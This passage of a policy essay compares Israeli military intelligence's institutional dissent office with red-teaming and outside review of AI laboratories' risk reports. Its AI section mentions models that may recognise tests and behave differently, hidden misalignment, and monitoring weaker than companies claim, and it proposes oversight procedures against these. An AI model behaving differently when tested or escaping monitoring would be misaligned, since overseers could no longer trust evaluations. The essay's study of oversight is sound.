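By his account, the notes went to all decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. The Times of Israel article mentions no reply, new assessment or order to reinforce the border. It also does not say whether either note was an Ipcha paper, which would have required a reply.

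At about the same time, Yaron Finkelman, the general in charge of Israel's southern front, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas in Gaza. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's Research Division, describes the request in *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר* ("The 'Perfect Storm' That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October"). Aman gave the task to the head of the division's Palestinian team, who was responsible for the original assessment and concluded that there was no reason to change it.

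Other accounts are hard to reconcile with the reported warnings. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the Review Department disagreed about Hamas's intentions, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Uri Bar-Joseph, comparing 1973 with 2023 in a Maarachot collection, finds no known case of a middle-ranking or senior intelligence officer challenging the belief that Hamas was deterred. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found "no systematic effort to challenge" that belief.

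The account of the four warnings rests on a letter their author wrote on 3 December 2023, when all intelligence officers had a reason to show they had seen the attack coming. But he named dates and meetings that other people attended, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. He probably gave the warnings, and they probably had so little effect that well-informed writers later did not know about them.

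The military inquiry also found that nobody, even at the lowest level of intelligence, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. Hanauer and Connell reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses. They write that junior analysts and border sentries repeatedly warned of a large-scale attack and that their superiors ignored them. One of these analysts, Sergeant V. of Aman's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, wrote that Hamas had trained to carry out "Jericho Wall", its plan for a major assault, which Israel had obtained. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

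Sergeant V. had evidence of what Hamas was preparing to do, and the head of the Review Department had an argument about why it might act soon. The evidence and the argument together would have made a much stronger case. Nothing in the quoted passages shows that he had seen her warnings. She had sent them to only a few people, according to Kuperwasser, and nobody filed a formal differing opinion before the attack.

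Hanauer and Connell also conclude that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions, even though the Review Department had existed for decades. According to Kuperwasser, the department lost influence mainly because readers knew that its assessments arguing the opposite view did not necessarily reflect its own opinion. If he is right, this also led readers to take less seriously the warnings its officers did believe.

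Bar-Joseph found much more open disagreement inside Aman in 1973 than in 2023. Several branch heads and senior collection officers thought war was coming in 1973. He attributes that failure almost entirely to misinterpreting evidence, and the 2023 failure mainly to not collecting evidence that Hamas intended to attack. On that view, a dissenting office had less evidence to draw on in 2023 than it would have had in 1973.

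Even an officer who believed the warning might have prepared for a much smaller attack. Southern Command's worst case was an incursion by about 70 people at two points, according to Zitun, but about 5,000 crossed. Preparing for the smaller attack would still have put more soldiers on alert. Bar-Joseph argues that the danger of losing even one or two villages was enough to justify stronger defences.

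### Changes since the attack

In November 2025 the military chief, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Aman has also moved intelligence staff closer to combat units and is trying to overcome the arrogance and false assumptions behind the failure. Elsewhere the military has introduced new warning systems and AI tools (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*).

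There is little evidence of reform in the Review Department itself. Kuperwasser writes that Aman and the Shin Bet have begun to strengthen internal review, but he does not say how. He wants analysts to do more of it themselves by stating their doubts in every assessment, and gives an example from the night before the attack. If analysts had seen a 30% chance that the signs pointed to a limited ground operation, and a 70% chance that any such operation was not imminent, the chance of an imminent attack would have been 30% of 30%, or 9%. He thinks that would have justified extensive precautions, given the consequences of being wrong.

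Dozens of Aman's active reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, complained to the State Comptroller that rigid ideas still stifle dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

Efforts to copy the office elsewhere in Israeli intelligence have been less successful than the original in Aman, according to Michael's INSS review. It describes limited attempts in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, and several attempts to run a joint review body. A joint body might have helped on Gaza. Kuperwasser counts at least five organisations or units with some responsibility for warning of an attack by Hamas. They worked from similar information with similar methods, and all of them misjudged the threat.

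### How to judge a dissenting office

The Maarachot history plays down accuracy and judges the office by its influence on how senior officers and analysts think. In the Syrian case, it says that whether the reviewers correctly predicted Assad's survival is unimportant, because they had created a debate about the right question.

A simple count of how often the office was right would be weak evidence of how well its reviewers argued. An Ipcha paper that reverses a yes-or-no claim is right exactly when the prevailing assessment is wrong. If half of these papers proved correct, that would show that the Research Division was often wrong on the subjects chosen.

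But the historians' standard is hard to fail. If a dissent proves right, it vindicates the office. If it proves wrong, the office can say that it improved the debate, and if nobody listens, the office can blame the audience. The historians also argue that the office costs so little that it needs to be right only a few times to be worthwhile, which makes accuracy part of the test again. Their four main stories come from almost fifty years of work, and they provide no full list of dissents that proved wrong or caused needless alarm, so readers cannot weigh the successes against the failures.

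A stricter test of influence is to look for specific effects, such as a changed assessment or decision, or a new order to collect intelligence. The historians concede that in the cases they studied, critical thinking had little power to change intelligence assessments or army policy. Kashi thought the reviewers were much better at analysis than at persuasion. The clearest practical effect in any of these cases was the search for the Syrian reactor, which began with a paper by an analyst in the Research Division.

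## Building a similar office in an AI laboratory or safety institute

AI companies already have many people looking for faults, most of them in "red teams". These teams usually attack a model, trying to make it give dangerous instructions or behave in other ways its developers did not intend, and report the flaws they find. In the older sense of the term, a red team attacks a plan or a conclusion, such as a company's belief that its model is safe enough to release. Only this older kind resembles Aman's Review Department.

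A laboratory can test a model thoroughly and still misjudge the risk. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or the staff may have left the most important danger off their list. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem, just as further reports of Egyptian deployments in 1973 did not lead Israeli intelligence to abandon the Concept.

No well-known proposal suggests that AI laboratories copy Ipcha Mistabra. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) mention it in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, but only in a history of red-teaming. They argue that the AI industry concentrates too much on flaws in individual models, and that red teams should question a project's assumptions from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all. *A "Red Team" to rigorously explore possible futures*, written for the effective altruism movement, calls for a standing team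 of devil's advocates to find ways well-meant projects could backfire, but mentions neither the Israeli office nor AI laboratories.

### Who already challenges a laboratory's conclusions

The closest internal equivalent is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced that he was leading a new Alignment Stress-Testing team there. Its mandate was to attack Anthropic's evaluations and its alignment techniques, which are its methods for making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Other staff would test whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger a safety commitment, and Hubinger's team would examine whether those tests and commitments were good enough. He wrote that a serious, sceptical effort that found nothing very dangerous would provide some reassurance but no guarantee.

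The team also reviews risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from harmful autonomous actions by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler and an external one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which made the process more public than the work of Aman's reviewers has ever been. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and the Stress-Testing team's draft review.

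METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. However, METR found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, a record that an unreleased model lacks.

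In May METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

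In Aman's terms, these are mostly peer reviews, with some features of a shadow assessment. METR usually accepts the rating and disputes the reasons for it. None of these reviews makes the full case that the risk is high, as an Ipcha paper would.

On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Five days later, Anthropic changed its position, saying in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current models. There is no public evidence that the review caused the announcement.

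For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on 15 October that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their reports.

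OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate the company from within as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

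OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews would suit assigned dissent because the safety case already states a claim to dispute and the company has to make a decision. It could require a short opposing paper at each review without adding another stage.

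| Function | What it challenges | Answers to | Access | Right to publish | Duty to reply to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aman's Review Department | Research Division assessments | Head of Aman | Broad access to intelligence | Internal papers only | Written reply and a meeting, for Ipcha papers |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Alignment techniques, evaluations and risk reports | Anthropic | Internal | Anthropic published its 2025 review | None known |
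| METR's October 2026 review | One section of a risk report | METR | The internal report only | Subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions | None known |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic's models and safety practices | METR | Similar to an employee's | No veto; some redactions | None known |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Subjects agreed with OpenAI | Their own organisations | Within an agreed scope | Independent, with possible redactions and delays | None known |

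Companies sometimes answer their critics voluntarily, but a laboratory under pressure could stop answering. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to more than two dozen of METR's questions as part of a voluntary review. Aman's 2008 procedure, by contrast, required a reply, although the Research Division failed to send one in 2010.

### Internal audit and safety institutes

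Internal auditors could give critics inside an AI company a stronger position. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that companies building the most advanced models should have them, as large corporations commonly do. Internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett thinks they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that auditors slow the company down, that they can come under senior management's influence, and that their usefulness depends on how well they spot bad practices.

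An auditor would not necessarily do the work of the Review Department. He might confirm that the right people had signed a risk report and that the tests took place as described, without asking whether the report's argument about misalignment was sound. But he would be well placed to check whether the people who wrote the report had answered a dissent and done what they promised. Aman's procedure has no known equivalent of that check.

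Safety institutes are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI, and some, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test companies' models. Institutes can challenge a company's conclusions, but none is publicly known to have a permanent office that challenges its own. Such an office would be useful where ministers depend on one institute for nearly all their technical advice, as Israel's cabinet once depended on Aman. An institute has no product to sell, but it may need a company's cooperation to see unreleased models, and so have a reason to avoid offending the company.

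A small institute could start by borrowing two experienced evaluators from an institute in another country, whose careers would not depend on the people they criticised. If the host institute's staff concluded that a model lacked some dangerous ability, the visitors would argue that the tests had missed it. Ministers would receive the finding, the dissent and the staff's reply together.

### An illustration: reversing a "low" risk rating

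The procedure and percentages below are invented for illustration, but the claim is real. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The risk was rated very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The reviewers first need a sharper version of the claim. "Low" is as vague as Aman's statement that the likelihood of war had "risen". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about AI companies in general. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that their claims about loss-of-control risk are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. The reviewers might propose this wording:

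> Between now and the next risk report, there is less than a 1% chance that a model covered by this report will play a substantial part in causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions.

The risk report's lead author has two working days to accept or correct the sentence, so he cannot later say that the dissent attacks a view he never held.

The next step is to find the argument's weakest point. Anthropic supports its rating with eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected. Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the first claim.

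Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model has hidden misalignment serious enough to lead to an attempt at catastrophic harm. Suppose also that safeguards would fail to stop the attempt 40% of the time. The risk from this source is then 0.8% (2% × 40%), which is below the 1% limit. If the chance of such misalignment is really 5%, the risk is 2%, twice the limit. The reviewers only have to show that the evidence cannot distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% chance, not that the model is misaligned.

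The reversed claim, that the chance is at least 1%, could be defended as follows. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that hidden misalignment is unlikely, but those models were less capable, and the company concedes in the report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also relies on an alignment assessment, but concedes that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If a model recognised the tests, several pieces of reassuring evidence that seem independent could be wrong for the same reason. Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was a weaker safeguard than public evidence suggested.

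This paper is deliberately one-sided and should carry a label saying so. The reviewers should also state their own estimate in a separate sentence. Without that estimate, readers may discount even the warnings the office believes, as they may have done in Aman.

A possible timetable, counted in working days from the first message, is:

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dissent office | Sends the sharpened claim to the risk report's lead author |
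| 2 | Lead author | Accepts or corrects the wording |
| 12 | Dissent office | Delivers the reverse case |
| 22 | Lead author | Replies in writing, point by point |
| 25 | Independent director | Chairs a meeting of both sides |
| 27 | The same director | Issues a written decision with reasons |
| 60 | Internal audit | Checks what followed and reports to the board |

If the reply is late, the company does not release the model or give it new powers inside the company until the reply arrives. If the model is already in use, the delay is automatically referred to the board. The embedded assessors receive the whole file and may disclose publicly that a deadline has passed, even if the company redacts the technical details.

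The head of the office should not be an executive or have helped to write the risk report. Aman's procedure has no such rule. At Anthropic, the head could be chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that selects some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

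The director can change the rating, order more evidence or leave the rating alone, but must explain the choice. A year without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the risk was 0.8% or 2%, so the decision should name something people can observe sooner. The director might order an independent measurement of how reliably monitoring detects the incidents it targets, and state in advance which result would raise the rating. At day 60, the auditor would check whether anyone had made the measurement and acted on it.

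### Objections

Managers may capture the office. Gyges (2026) makes this argument about outside assessors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, saying that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

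METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discusses compromises it made in working with companies. Cotra's answer is to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators and companies cannot easily get away with choosing friendly ones. This works only if companies allow publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster.

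Gyges is right about authority, since an embedded assessor can embarrass a company but cannot make it do anything. An internal office is even more exposed to pressure because the company pays its staff. The board can reduce that pressure by setting the office's budget for several years, appointing its head, and guaranteeing reviewers a comparable job when they leave the office. These measures cannot remove the pressure if the directors themselves want reassurance.

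Dissent may also become a formality. A company could commission a few opposing papers each year, reply politely and cite the exercise as proof of its caution. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming AI systems becomes performative without a process for turning findings into improvements. The office should publish an annual count of its papers, the late replies to them and the decisions that changed. If no decisions change for two years, the board should commission an outside review and be willing to close the office. *A "Red Team" to rigorously explore possible futures* proposes a similar rule, under which the team would disband if it found that its mission was likely to backfire badly.

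Even a well-run office will face commercial pressure. A laboratory can lose customers and investors if it delays a release, and a reviewer who causes the delay will be unpopular with colleagues who may own shares. Executives can reasonably object that critics could hold up any product indefinitely. Strict deadlines can prevent this if they bind both sides. Reviewers who miss the deadline for the reverse case should lose their chance to submit it, and the product team should not be able to proceed without replying. Reviewers' pay should also not depend on the company's share price. Even with these rules, directors in a close race may accept the dissent's reasoning and still release the model to protect revenue.

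A company can abolish an office that criticizes it. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Superalignment was a research group rather than a dissenting office, but its history shows how little a public promise protects a team inside a company. A dissenting office's charter should require a board vote, published reasons and notice to the embedded assessors before anyone can close the office. Keeping the office small should also help protect it, because a handful of reviewers would not need a fifth of a laboratory's computing power and the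 company would gain less by cutting them.

A handful of people may not keep up with new models, however. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. If a reverse case takes three weeks to write, the company may already have replaced the model it concerns. The office can limit the problem by challenging only the few conclusions on which major decisions depend. It can also reopen a case when a measured capability or the amount of autonomous work passes a set level, instead of waiting for the next risk report.

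AI can also do some of the reading and drafting. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch inconsistencies that tired people miss, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's models are misaligned. A review by one of those models is least trustworthy if they are misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, which is the case the office most needs to catch. Reviewers could use a model from another developer, although models trained in similar ways may share the same faults. People should still choose the claim to attack, check the decisive evidence themselves and sign the paper.
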